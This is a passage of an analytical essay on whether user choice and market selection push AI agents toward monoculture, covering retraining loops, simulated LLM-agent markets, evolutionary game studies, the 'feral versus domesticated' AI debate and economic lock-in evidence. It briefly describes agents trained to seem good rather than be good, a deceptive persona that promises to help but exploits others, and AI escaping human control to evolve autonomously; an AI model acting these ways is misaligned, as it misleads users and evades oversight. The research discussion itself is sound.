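The results on competing providers count against the idea that user demand always leads to monoculture, but how far they apply to AI agents depends mostly on whether an agent has to compromise between its users. Y and Z each had a single setting, so neither could suit both programmers and lawyers. A general-purpose agent reads the user's request and may remember earlier ones. If it can tell lawyers from programmers, it can give full explanations to lawyers and brief answers to programmers. One agent could then have zero loss for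 everyone. A specialised rival could not serve any of them better, so retraining would no longer push the market toward segmentation.

Some compromises would remain. An agent can't be both the cheapest and the most thorough on the same task, and it may not be able to work out what a new user wants. How much these compromises matter for current agents has to be measured, and can't be inferred from simulations in which linear models predict commuting times or film ratings.

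Providers also train language-model agents on much data that doesn't come from their own users, including public text and artificial tasks. This weakens the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. Suppose Y and Z each get half their training data from the whole population. Programmers and lawyers still separate, but reaching 99 percent takes 17 rounds instead of 9. The settings approach 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0 and 1, so the two agents remain more alike.

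The simulated users who choose by quality respond to their true losses, which real users may not know. A lawyer whose agent misses an important case may not find out for months, if ever. If users can't see such errors, they will move toward agents that seem good, and providers that retrain on their reactions will train their agents to seem good too.

The theorems about competing providers also assume convex losses, which means training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Large neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Narang and colleagues repeated their census simulation with small neural networks and again found overspecialisation, which probing reduced. But each network had just 64 hidden units and predicted only whether someone had a job.

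## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

In the retraining models, simple predictors competed with each other. Several recent experiments instead applied selection to language models, or to programs that language models wrote. The experimenters still have to decide which agents copy which, how often, and how strongly success affects copying, and these choices affect how much variety survives.

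### A market where agents go bankrupt

In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, twenty agents each start with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, they all get the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and any answer earns 100 units. In one version of the market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents pay 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they write.

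An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 creates its replacement's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five survivors with the highest average profit per round. In a third version, which has no money, two random agents leave each round, and any agent's prompt can be the basis for a replacement. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times.

The agents never learn the payment rule, get no feedback and have no memory, so any change must come from selection among prompts or from the rewriting itself.

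| Version | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Final agents in the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy rose even without selection, though ten runs are too few to rule out chance. Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore compare the final rounds of the three versions. They can attribute the 94 percent accuracy to selection, but not the longer answers in the same market, because only the accuracy is significantly higher than in the version without selection, where it was 67 percent. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had no such control. Cooperation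 rose over ten generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, and biased copying could explain part of these changes.

In the market that charged for tokens, selection had to work against any such bias. That market put no price on accuracy, but agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes. Length and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. By the end, prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

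### How much of the concentration comes from selection

Lineages die out faster when more agents are replaced. On average, 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt in the market with fines and 1.99 in the market with token charges. Yet the average agent's initial net loss was almost the same in both. Counting the 100 units it earned for each answer, it lost 215 units a round with fines (at 37 percent accuracy) and 209 with token charges (at 309 tokens).

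The two markets diverged as the agents adapted. By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines earned 70 units a round, so bankruptcies became rare. In the other market, the average agent still lost 60 units a round, because only agents that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could make a profit. At that rate, a new agent would go bankrupt in its seventeenth round.

Over a whole run, this comes to about 19 replacements with fines and 50 with token charges. The version without selection also had about 50, which makes it a good comparison for the market with token charges. That many random replacements should leave descendants of about six of the twenty founders, close to the 6.7 that Pilgrim and colleagues observed. With token charges, eight of the ten runs ended with descendants of only one founder. Based on the averages, the other two runs must have ended with descendants of two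 and three founders, with the largest lineage at around 65 percent.

The market with fines had fewer than half as many replacements as the version without selection, but its largest lineage was bigger. Running the market for longer might not have made it much more concentrated, because selection by bankruptcy almost stops once most agents are profitable. The replicator equation has no profitability threshold, so the best agent keeps gaining share relative to one that is merely good. If real users replace an agent only when it fails them badly, the market with fines may describe their choices better than the equation does.

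The rule for choosing parents also narrows ancestry. In the replicator equation, an agent's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average. Here, the five most profitable agents are equally likely to be copied, and the rest can't be copied at all. The ranking uses an agent's average profit over its whole life, so a lucky start can help it for several rounds. The version without selection draws parents from the entire population, so it doesn't control for these effects. A better control would rank agents by random scores kept for life. The experiment shows that the token market concentrated far more than it would have under drift, but not how much of that concentration required lasting differences between prompts.

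### Common descent and similar behaviour

Two agents descended from the same founder can behave differently, because Claude rewrites the prompt at every replacement and can change its structure, framing and constraints. After several rewrites, their prompts may not share a single sentence.

Agents from different founders can also behave alike. In the market with fines, about five lineages survived, but the agents were right 94 percent of the time. Two agents that are each this accurate on the same questions must give the same answer at least 88 percent of the time. The token market was close to a monoculture of lineages, but its agents were right only 10 percent of the time. Since there are many ways to get a ten-digit number wrong, they could have disagreed on nearly every question. They were alike in writing little and usually being wrong, but we would need to compare their answers, not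 just their average accuracy, to tell whether they made the same mistakes.

All twenty agents ran on the same model from the start, so the experiment can't show whether selection would favour one base model over another.

### Users who copy better-paid peers

Base models compete in the simulation in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 512 users has an assistant that plays games against other users' assistants. A user chooses one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and tells it to be either collective or selfish. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each game and attitude beforehand, first in plain language and then as code, and the assistant plays by running one of these programs.

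There are three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** each player keeps one point or contributes it. Contributions are worth double, and the whole group shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone gets two points if at least half the group contributes, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps one point.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a resource that grows back, and those who don't hold back take twice as much as those who do.

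After playing four games, each user looks at one random peer and copies that peer's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_peer − π_own)))

where π is the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 and β is the strength of selection. Willis and colleagues set β to 1. A user then copies an equally successful peer half the time. Even if the peer has the worst possible payoff and the user the best, the probability is still 27 percent.

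Copying goes both ways, so most of it cancels out. If the gap in payoff is small, the net change follows the replicator equation at half speed, with a lot of noise. In each generation, a user also has a 0.25 percent chance of switching to a random other model and the same chance of switching attitude. The shares below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations and over 100 runs, and each model's share combines both attitudes.

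| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Effective number of models | Selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 2.7 | 60% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 2.6 | 82% |
| Common pool | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 1.4 | 44% |
| Public goods | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 1.7 | 89% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 1.3 | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 2.7 | 81% |

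No model leads in every setting. Gemini has 84 percent of users in the common-pool game with groups of 4, but 19 percent with groups of 64. If people chose a separate assistant for each kind of task, different models might therefore lead in different tasks, which would be a form of segmentation.

Attitudes converge more than models do. With groups of 64, at least 80% of users end up selfish in every game. In the public goods game, this happens because a player who contributes a point gets back half a point in a group of 4 but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. Small groups also help cooperation because some of them happen to consist entirely of collective players, and those groups do well.

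In the common-pool game with groups of 64, three models are in wide use, but users achieve only 15 percent of the possible gain over the worst outcome. The market looks diverse if measured by the number of brands, even though most of the assistants are overusing the same resource.

Programs that share an attitude can still behave differently. Willis and colleagues tested every program against all 5,461 possible histories of a short four-player game and measured how much the responses differed, on a scale where responses drawn at random would score 1. In the public goods game, GPT's selfish programs score 0.8 and its collective ones 1.3, so a shift toward selfish users makes behaviour more uniform. In the collective-risk game, the selfish programs score 1.2 and the collective ones 0.7, so the same shift makes behaviour more varied.

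### What averages over 100 runs can hide

Claude's average share of 47 percent in the table could reflect lasting coexistence, in which Claude holds about half the market in every run. It could also reflect a monoculture with an unpredictable winner, in which Claude takes the whole market in 47 percent of runs and none of it in the rest.

Willis and colleagues don't report the shares in individual runs, but their standard errors partly indicate whether runs ended with a single combination of model and attitude or a mixture. In the common-pool game with groups of 64, selfish Claude users had an average share of 38 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The standard error would have been about 5 points if one combination had taken over the whole population in every run, so most runs must have ended with a mixture.

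The mixtures differed a lot between runs, though. With 100 runs, a standard error of 2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 20 points. Selfish GPT users average 29 percent, also with a standard error of 2 points, so the leader probably varied from run to run. The result is clearer in the collective-risk game with groups of 64, where selfish GPT users average 80 percent with a standard error of 1 point, so GPT must have led in nearly every run.

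Averaging shares across runs also makes a market look more diverse than it is. If all three models were equally good, each would average about a third of users over 100 runs, which gives an effective number of 3. But with 512 users and this much random copying, drift would make the shares unequal within each run. The squared shares would add up to about 0.44 on average, for an effective number of 2.3.

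Random switching keeps models with lower payoffs from disappearing, as mutation does in the replicator-mutator equation. At these rates, a model whose payoff is always 0.05 below the leader's would keep a share of around 5 percent. The small shares in the table may therefore reflect random switching rather than any advantage those models have when rare.

The appendices vary two settings. Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 changes little. The strength of selection matters much more:

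| Game | Group size | Effective number of models, β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Common pool | 4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Public goods | 64 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Common pool | 64 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

In all six cases, the market concentrates more as users respond more strongly to payoffs (a higher β). A higher β can also change which model leads. In the common-pool game with groups of 64, Claude leads GPT by 47 to 35 percent when β is 1, but GPT leads by 65 to 31 percent when β is 4. The simulation could therefore predict anything from about equal shares for the three models to near-monoculture, depending on β, which nobody has measured for real users of AI assistants.

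Willis and colleagues also leave out brand loyalty, switching costs and every preference unrelated to payoff. Loyalty would guarantee some models a minimum share. Switching costs would stop users from moving for a small gain, so models of similar quality could coexist for longer. The simulation also has no network effects between users of the same model and no provider that learns from its users, both of which would favor concentration. Willis and colleagues describe the results as an indication of risks, not a precise prediction.

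### A tournament with 24 players

In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote their programs in advance. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had models from OpenAI and Google choose every move in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players in this game do well if they cooperate, but each does better in any single round by defecting. The models competed against ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

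Most of the tournaments started with two copies of each of twelve players and lasted five phases. After each phase, a player's number of copies was multiplied by the square of its score relative to the average, then rounded. The language models almost always survived, and in one tournament Google's Gemini displaced all but one of its rivals.

Survival was fairly easy under this rule. A player with two copies loses both in the rounding only if it scores less than half the average, and gains a third only if it scores about 12 percent above average. A final adjustment to keep the total at 24 can also add or remove copies. Five phases are too few to tell a player that would last from one that is slowly disappearing. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of the four main tournaments only once, so we can't know whether Gemini would succeed again.

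### Measured payoffs in the replicator equation

Researchers can avoid small populations by measuring how well each kind of agent does against every other kind, then using the replicator equation to calculate what would happen if agents with higher payoffs spread. No agent gains or loses users in these studies.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, did this with three personas of one small model, Gemma 3. The neutral persona maximises its own payoff, the benevolent one avoids deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceptive one tries to mislead them. Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without messages, and the experimenters reversed one action in ten at random. There were 15 games for each pairing. The payoff matrix in the paper, in points per round, is:

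| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

The benevolent persona has the highest payoff against every persona, so in the replicator equation it takes over any population that includes it. But in a population of neutral agents, its lead is only 0.01 points per round. Its takeover there also lowers the average payoff, from 2.33 when every agent is neutral to 1.90 when every agent is benevolent.

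A lead of 0.01 could easily be due to chance in 15 games, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games 2,000 times and solved the equation for each sample. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 percent of samples. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 percent and an all-deceptive one in 26 percent. The last two figures add up to more than 100 percent because some samples had more than one stable monoculture. A rest point with all three personas in use appeared in 4.6 percent of samples without messages and 0.05 percent with them. The prediction of monoculture was therefore more robust than the prediction of which persona would win.

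The winner may also depend on the game. In a second experiment, four agents shared apples that stopped growing unless some agents cleaned up pollution instead of harvesting. With messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones got 7.13 points per round, while each of the others got 1.38. Without messages, the figures were 3.76 and 2.14. The deceptive agent promised to clean but harvested instead, and the others couldn't exclude it. Messages favoured benevolent agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game they made it easier for deceptive agents to invade.

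Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also found that the prediction depended on the game. In their experiments, agents built on Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them and could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped.

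Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs from two games into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses points when its opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. There, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, there were two stable monocultures, one of cooperative agents and one of deceptive agents, and the starting shares determined which one the population reached.

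Each of these studies used only one model, so the personas and objectives that took over were instructions given to the same model, and their success is not evidence about competition between base models. The experimenters also chose which three types to include, and a fourth might have been able to invade the winner.

### Several programs, one behaviour

Selection can make behaviour uniform while several variants survive. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, using eight short programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. The programs are simple rules, not language models, although language models wrote most of the computer-checked proofs of how each pair would play.

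Three of the programs matter most. CooperateBot always cooperates. TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Mutual cooperation earns each program 2 points and mutual defection earns 0. If only one program defects, it earns 3 and the other loses 1.

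Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator equation from 1,000 random starting mixes. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, but with different programs:

| Programs left | Runs |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| DupocBot and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DupocBot alone | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DupocBot | 7 |

Every run ended in a behavioural monoculture, but only eight ended in a market monoculture. The three survivors always cooperate with one another, so they each score exactly 2 points and their shares stop changing.

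This diversity is fragile in a finite population, because drift would keep changing the programs' shares. The surviving programs may be indistinguishable when they play each other, but some are better than others at keeping defectors out. DefectBot, which always defects, earns 3 points against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two survivors, so it can invade once CooperateBot makes up more than two thirds of the population. Another program, OBot, can invade once TitForTatBot is more than twice as common as DupocBot. DupocBot is the only program that both players use, at least some of the time, in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

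The common behaviour also depends on transparency, which is how much programs know about each other. In a second set of simulations, each program gets only partial information about its opponent and cooperates if it is confident enough that cooperation is appropriate. At one level of required confidence, every population ends in mutual defection when transparency is 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in full cooperation when it is 0.48.

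These results depend on exact ties, which are less likely among commercial agents that differ in price, speed and quality.

### Domesticated or feral

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how agents would reproduce. Whether deployed AI undergoes comparable selection is disputed. The virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued in *PNAS* in 2026 that evolvable AI may soon emerge. They define it in the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

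The abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried about AI that has escaped human control. A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that such AI could pass on acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for random mutations. The researchers want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

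Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* argues that a language model might find useful code elsewhere and add it to itself, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. If agents did this often, it would be much harder to infer anything from their lineages. A successful trait could spread to every agent on the market without any agent gaining share, which would lead to behavioural monoculture in a market that still looked diverse.

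The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks that current AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had already accepted that superintelligent AI could be a grave danger if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced autonomously and competed without human supervision. Boudry later condensed the argument of a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, into a *PNAS* reply, *Domesticated, not feral*.

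In another article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that both sides want more evolutionary thinking in the debate about AI risk and think the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that he accepts the danger of uncontrolled evolution but considers their view of how close it is "overstated". They respond with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. This supports acting early but doesn't show that feral AI is close.

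User choice can produce a monoculture even if Boudry is right. Users themselves select variants when they install a colleague's agent or drop one that disappoints them, and the replicator equation applies to domesticated variants as much as to feral ones. Human control does make a monoculture easier to reverse, because a provider can bring back a variant that has lost all its users, whereas a variant lost in an ecosystem without breeders might be gone for good.

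But controlling reproduction doesn't guarantee that breeders get what they want. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues was a breeder scenario by the abstract's definition, since the experimenters set the payment rule and decided how agents were copied. The rule that charged for tokens still produced agents that were nearly always wrong.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as running the usual tests of the model. For user choice, that assessment could start with what Pilgrim and colleagues recorded in their market: how often agents get replaced, which prompts descend from which, and whether behaviour changes faster than it would without selection.

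## Tests of market selection outside AI

In the experiments with language models, the researchers decided how agents reproduced. Nobody sets such rules for an ordinary market, and economists have applied the replicator equation to firms since the 1980s, so they have had time to check it against data. In the market version, a firm's share s_i grows with the gap between its efficiency e_i and the share-weighted average ē:

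ds_i/dt = λ s_i (e_i − ē)

*Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) used replicator dynamics of this kind to study a population of competing firms. The factor λ, the speed of selection, measures how strongly an efficiency advantage turns into market share. Economists usually measure efficiency by unit cost, productivity or product quality, according to *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016).

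A test of market selection has to measure fitness by something other than growth and check whether that measure predicts growth. For agents, fitness is defined as the rate at which a variant gains users, and under that definition the replicator equation is true of every market, so no data could contradict it.

### Do more efficient firms grow faster?

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) tested for market selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. All the firms had at least 20 employees, and the American ones were all publicly traded. The study measured productivity as value added per employee and growth as the yearly change in sales, both relative to other firms in the same industry and country.

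They first asked why an industry's average productivity rises. Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, and produce 100 and 140 per worker. If the more productive firm's share of workers grows to 55 percent, the average rises from 120 to 122. It also rises to 122 if both firms improve by 2 and no one changes jobs. Only the first kind of rise comes from selection, and it contributed little in the data.

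| Median across industries | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the rise in productivity that came from workers moving between firms | 10% | −1% | 6% | 9% |
| Variance in yearly sales growth that productivity explains | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| The same, with growth and productivity averaged over three or four years | 10% | 15% | 10% | 15% |

Changes in productivity account for almost all of the explanatory power in the second row, while lasting differences in its level explain close to nothing. In a typical industry, a firm that becomes 10 percent more productive and stays that way grows about 2 percentage points faster that year. The next year, the effects of its current and past productivity cancel out, so the extra growth stops. If the firm had 10 percent of the market, it ends up with about 10.2 percent. Under the replicator equation, it would keep gaining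 share every year.

Even the estimated effect of productivity changes on firm growth may be too high, because growth can itself raise productivity. When orders surge, a firm sells more per worker until it hires. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth doesn't generally predict productivity, but their test can't detect an effect within the same year. They expect any remaining bias to make selection look stronger than it is.

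A factor that explains little of the variance in yearly growth can still matter in the long run, because a steady advantage accumulates while luck averages out. Suppose lasting differences in productivity explain 1 percent of the variance, and growth rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A firm one standard deviation above average in productivity would then grow 6 percentage points a year faster than a firm one standard deviation below. If the two started at the same size, the more productive firm would have 99 percent of their combined sales after 77 years. The results are compatible with selection this slow, but not with higher productivity letting one firm take over an industry within a few years.

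Dosi and colleagues suspect that they were partly comparing firms that don't compete. Few buyers choose between a Fiat 500, an Audi A4 and a Ferrari. If each segment has its own replicator equation, Ferrari's productivity relative to Fiat's doesn't predict which firm gains market share, but a firm that improves can still gain share within its segment. This would explain why changes in productivity matter more than levels, though it remains a conjecture until someone tests it with data on individual products. A study that pooled coding agents with customer-service agents could have the same problem.

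Other studies also found weak selection. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that current productivity explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variance in growth among French and Italian firms. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, followed a representative cohort of new American firms, where changes in relative productivity again drove selection. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but productivity accounted for only a modest part of the differences in exit rates.

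### Eight histories of the same music market

Buyers rarely know how productive a firm is, but they often know what other people buy. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) controlled that information in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website, Music Lab, where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Across two successive experiments, 14,341 people took part.

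The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the rest to eight "worlds", each with about 700 people per experiment. Visitors in a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, so the same market developed separately in each world.

Visible download counts made success more unequal. In both experiments, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was larger in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Each half was about as large as a world, so sample size alone can't explain the difference. The best songs, judged by their share in the independent group, rarely did badly,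 and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first, and success became even more unequal and unpredictable. Comparing the two experiments is less reliable than making comparisons within each one, because the participants also changed. Salganik and colleagues report that 36 percent were female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second, though they doubt that this had much effect.

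The eight worlds had the same songs and the same starting point, but copying led to different hits. The replicator equation with fixed fitness does not allow this, because it gives one outcome for each starting point and the best variant always wins. Anyone who saw only one world could easily have attributed a song's success to its quality. The same mistake is possible with AI agents, because we can observe only one market for them.

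Yet copying did not lead to monoculture. In 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments, every song had at least one download, and inequality had largely levelled off by the end. Listeners could try any song, even one nobody had downloaded, and could download several without giving any up. People who replace one agent with another do give one up, which is closer to the replicator equation, but they can also try an agent that none of their colleagues use.

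False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) ran another online music market, with 12,207 participants, and reversed the songs' popularity ranking. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, but the reversed ranking did not come true for the market as a whole. Inflated user numbers might therefore help some AI agents.

### How a market can lock in by chance

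In the Music Lab, popularity gave listeners information but didn't make a song better. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) considers technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became a standard account of how a market can get stuck with a worse product.

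Suppose equal numbers of programmers and lawyers arrive in random order, and each permanently chooses agent A or B. Programmers value A 10 points more than B, and lawyers value B 10 points more than A. Each user an agent gains raises its value by 0.1 points for everyone who chooses later.

At first, programmers choose A and lawyers choose B, so A's lead rises or falls at random by one with each new user. Once A leads by more than 100 users, its popularity outweighs the lawyers' preference, and everyone chooses A from then on. B wins if it gets that far ahead first. One of them is certain to win eventually, after about 10,000 choices on average, and each is equally likely to. If the programmers' preference were worth 15 points and the lawyers' 5, A would win about three times in four.

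Lock-in is hardly visible in the market shares at first. After 10,000 choices, a lead of 100 users gives A a share of 50.5 percent, so the effective number of variants is still almost 2. Because nobody ever leaves B in this model, A doesn't reach 99 percent until nearly 500,000 people have chosen. Both agents start from zero, and the order in which people arrive decides the winner, whereas the starting shares decided it in the earlier example of network effects.

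Increasing returns don't always lead to lock-in. Arthur points out that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. In the example, if popularity could add at most 5 points, it would never outweigh a preference worth 10. Cantner and Vannuccini cite a proof by the economists Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi that technologies can continue to share a market even if the benefits never level off, provided users differ enough.

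### Was QWERTY an accident?

Arthur's most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s so that the metal bars of his typewriter wouldn't jam. Typists learned the layout, employers bought typewriters that used it, and rival layouts died out. Arthur calls it "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing" and mentions a report that the Dvorak layout of 1932 is 35 percent faster.

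In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. The ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at only about 2 to 6 percent. With a gain that small, typists may stick with QWERTY because relearning isn't worth the trouble.

A newer objection is that QWERTY won on merit. On early typewriters, neighbouring bars tended to jam when struck one after the other. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, about 145,000 words, would involve striking neighbouring bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

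This is strong evidence against the idea that chance picked QWERTY, but not against lock-in. Arthur describes the most common real case of lock-in as a technology that suited the conditions of its time and stayed after they changed. Conditions have changed for QWERTY, since computer keyboards have no type bars to jam. Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is more damaging, because if QWERTY is about as good as any other layout, the market has lost very little by being stuck with it. The keyboard therefore shows that a standard can last for more than a century, but it is poor evidence that markets choose badly.

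### What carries over to AI agents

Users could probably select among agents more strongly than the weak link between productivity and growth suggests. A manufacturer that wants to double its sales may need to finance and build a new factory, and some owners don't want to expand at all. An agent provider can give the same software to any number of people, although it still has to pay for the computing power they use.

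Easy copying also helps rivals catch up, which can undo a monoculture. Cantner and Vannuccini discuss the economist Mariana Mazzucato's versions of the market equation, in which a firm's rate of improvement depends on its market share. Suppose a leader has 99 percent of the market and an efficiency of 1.0, while its rival has 1 percent and an efficiency of 0.8. If each firm improves by 10 percent a year times the share it *doesn't* have, the rival overtakes the leader in efficiency after a little over two years and starts to win users back. If improvement is instead proportional to the share a firm does have, for instance because it learns from its users, the leader gets further ahead. Agent providers can both learn from their own users and imitate their rivals, so either could happen.

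New agents also arrive much faster than new keyboards did. Arthur's model assumes an empty market at the start and a fixed set of options. Cantner and Vannuccini review models without these assumptions and conclude that lock-in is usually temporary. But a new agent may need to work with what people already use, which can favour compatible agents over better ones.

Some users can switch agents more easily than others. Users in Arthur's model choose once, but someone who types questions into a chat window can try another agent the same afternoon. Switching is harder for a company that has connected an agent to its databases, trained its staff on it and built its software around it, much as converting to another gauge is hard for a railway with an unusual one. Individual users might therefore keep switching while business customers stay locked in.

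Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the competing technologies or sets their prices. Agents have owners, who can buy an early lead with low prices and raise them later. Hummel and McAfee, in *Evolutionary Consumers Imply Monopolies Exit*, work out what a monopolist should charge consumers who follow the replicator equation. If x is the fraction who buy, v is what the product is worth to them and p is its price, then

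dx/dt = λ(v − p)x(1 − x)

If everyone values the product equally, the monopolist quickly moves to its most profitable share and then charges exactly v. That share is 1 − r/(λ(v − c)), where c is the cost per user and r is the rate at which the monopolist discounts future profits. With r at 5 percent a year and λ(v − c) at 0.5, the share is 90 percent.

If consumers differ in how much they value the product, the monopolist eventually loses all its customers. After a long time, almost everyone who values the product highly is using it. In the equation, people leave only after meeting someone who has already left, and hardly anyone has. The monopolist can therefore charge far too much for years before many customers go. In one simulation, its share falls from over 99 percent to 10 percent in 45 years if it discounts the future at 20 percent a year, but the same fall takes more than 450 years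 at 2 percent.

Hummel and McAfee treat this as a flaw in the equation, since real monopolies don't behave this way. They prove that the monopolist stays in business if consumers keep responding at some minimum speed even when nearly everyone, or nearly no one, buys. Real users can notice that the dominant agent's price has doubled without meeting someone who doesn't use it. The replicator equation is therefore least reliable when one agent has almost the whole market. It probably overstates how safe that agent is and how long a cheaper rival with very few users would need to grow.

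## Usage records and measured similarity of deployed models

The replicator equation is least reliable near monopoly, so it matters how close any AI agent has come to one. Public usage records cover consumer assistants, models that companies call through programming interfaces, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. These records mostly leave out the prompts and tools around a model, so they don't fully identify variants. The market's apparent concentration also depends on whether one counts people, time, money or tokens.

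### Consumer assistants

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly "collective" users in late September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). At the same event a year earlier, it reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI, 2025). Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025, according to an earnings report that the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes, and over 1 billion by 11 August 2026 (9to5Google, *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what’s next*, 2026).

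OpenAI's count therefore grew by about 50 percent and Gemini's by about 54 percent, with Gemini's growth taking nine and a half months. Using the actual dates, the gap in fitness is 0.0026 a week, and Gemini would need 34 years to go from an even split to 99 percent, so the two growth rates are nearly equal. If both increases had taken a year, the gap would be 0.025 a year and the same change would take about 180 years.

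But this is only a rough reading. If "more than 800 million" meant 850 million, OpenAI's growth would have been 41 percent. The 2025 figure covers ChatGPT alone, while the "collective" figure may include people who use only OpenAI's other products. OpenAI counts weekly users and Google counts monthly users. Anyone who uses both assistants appears in both totals.

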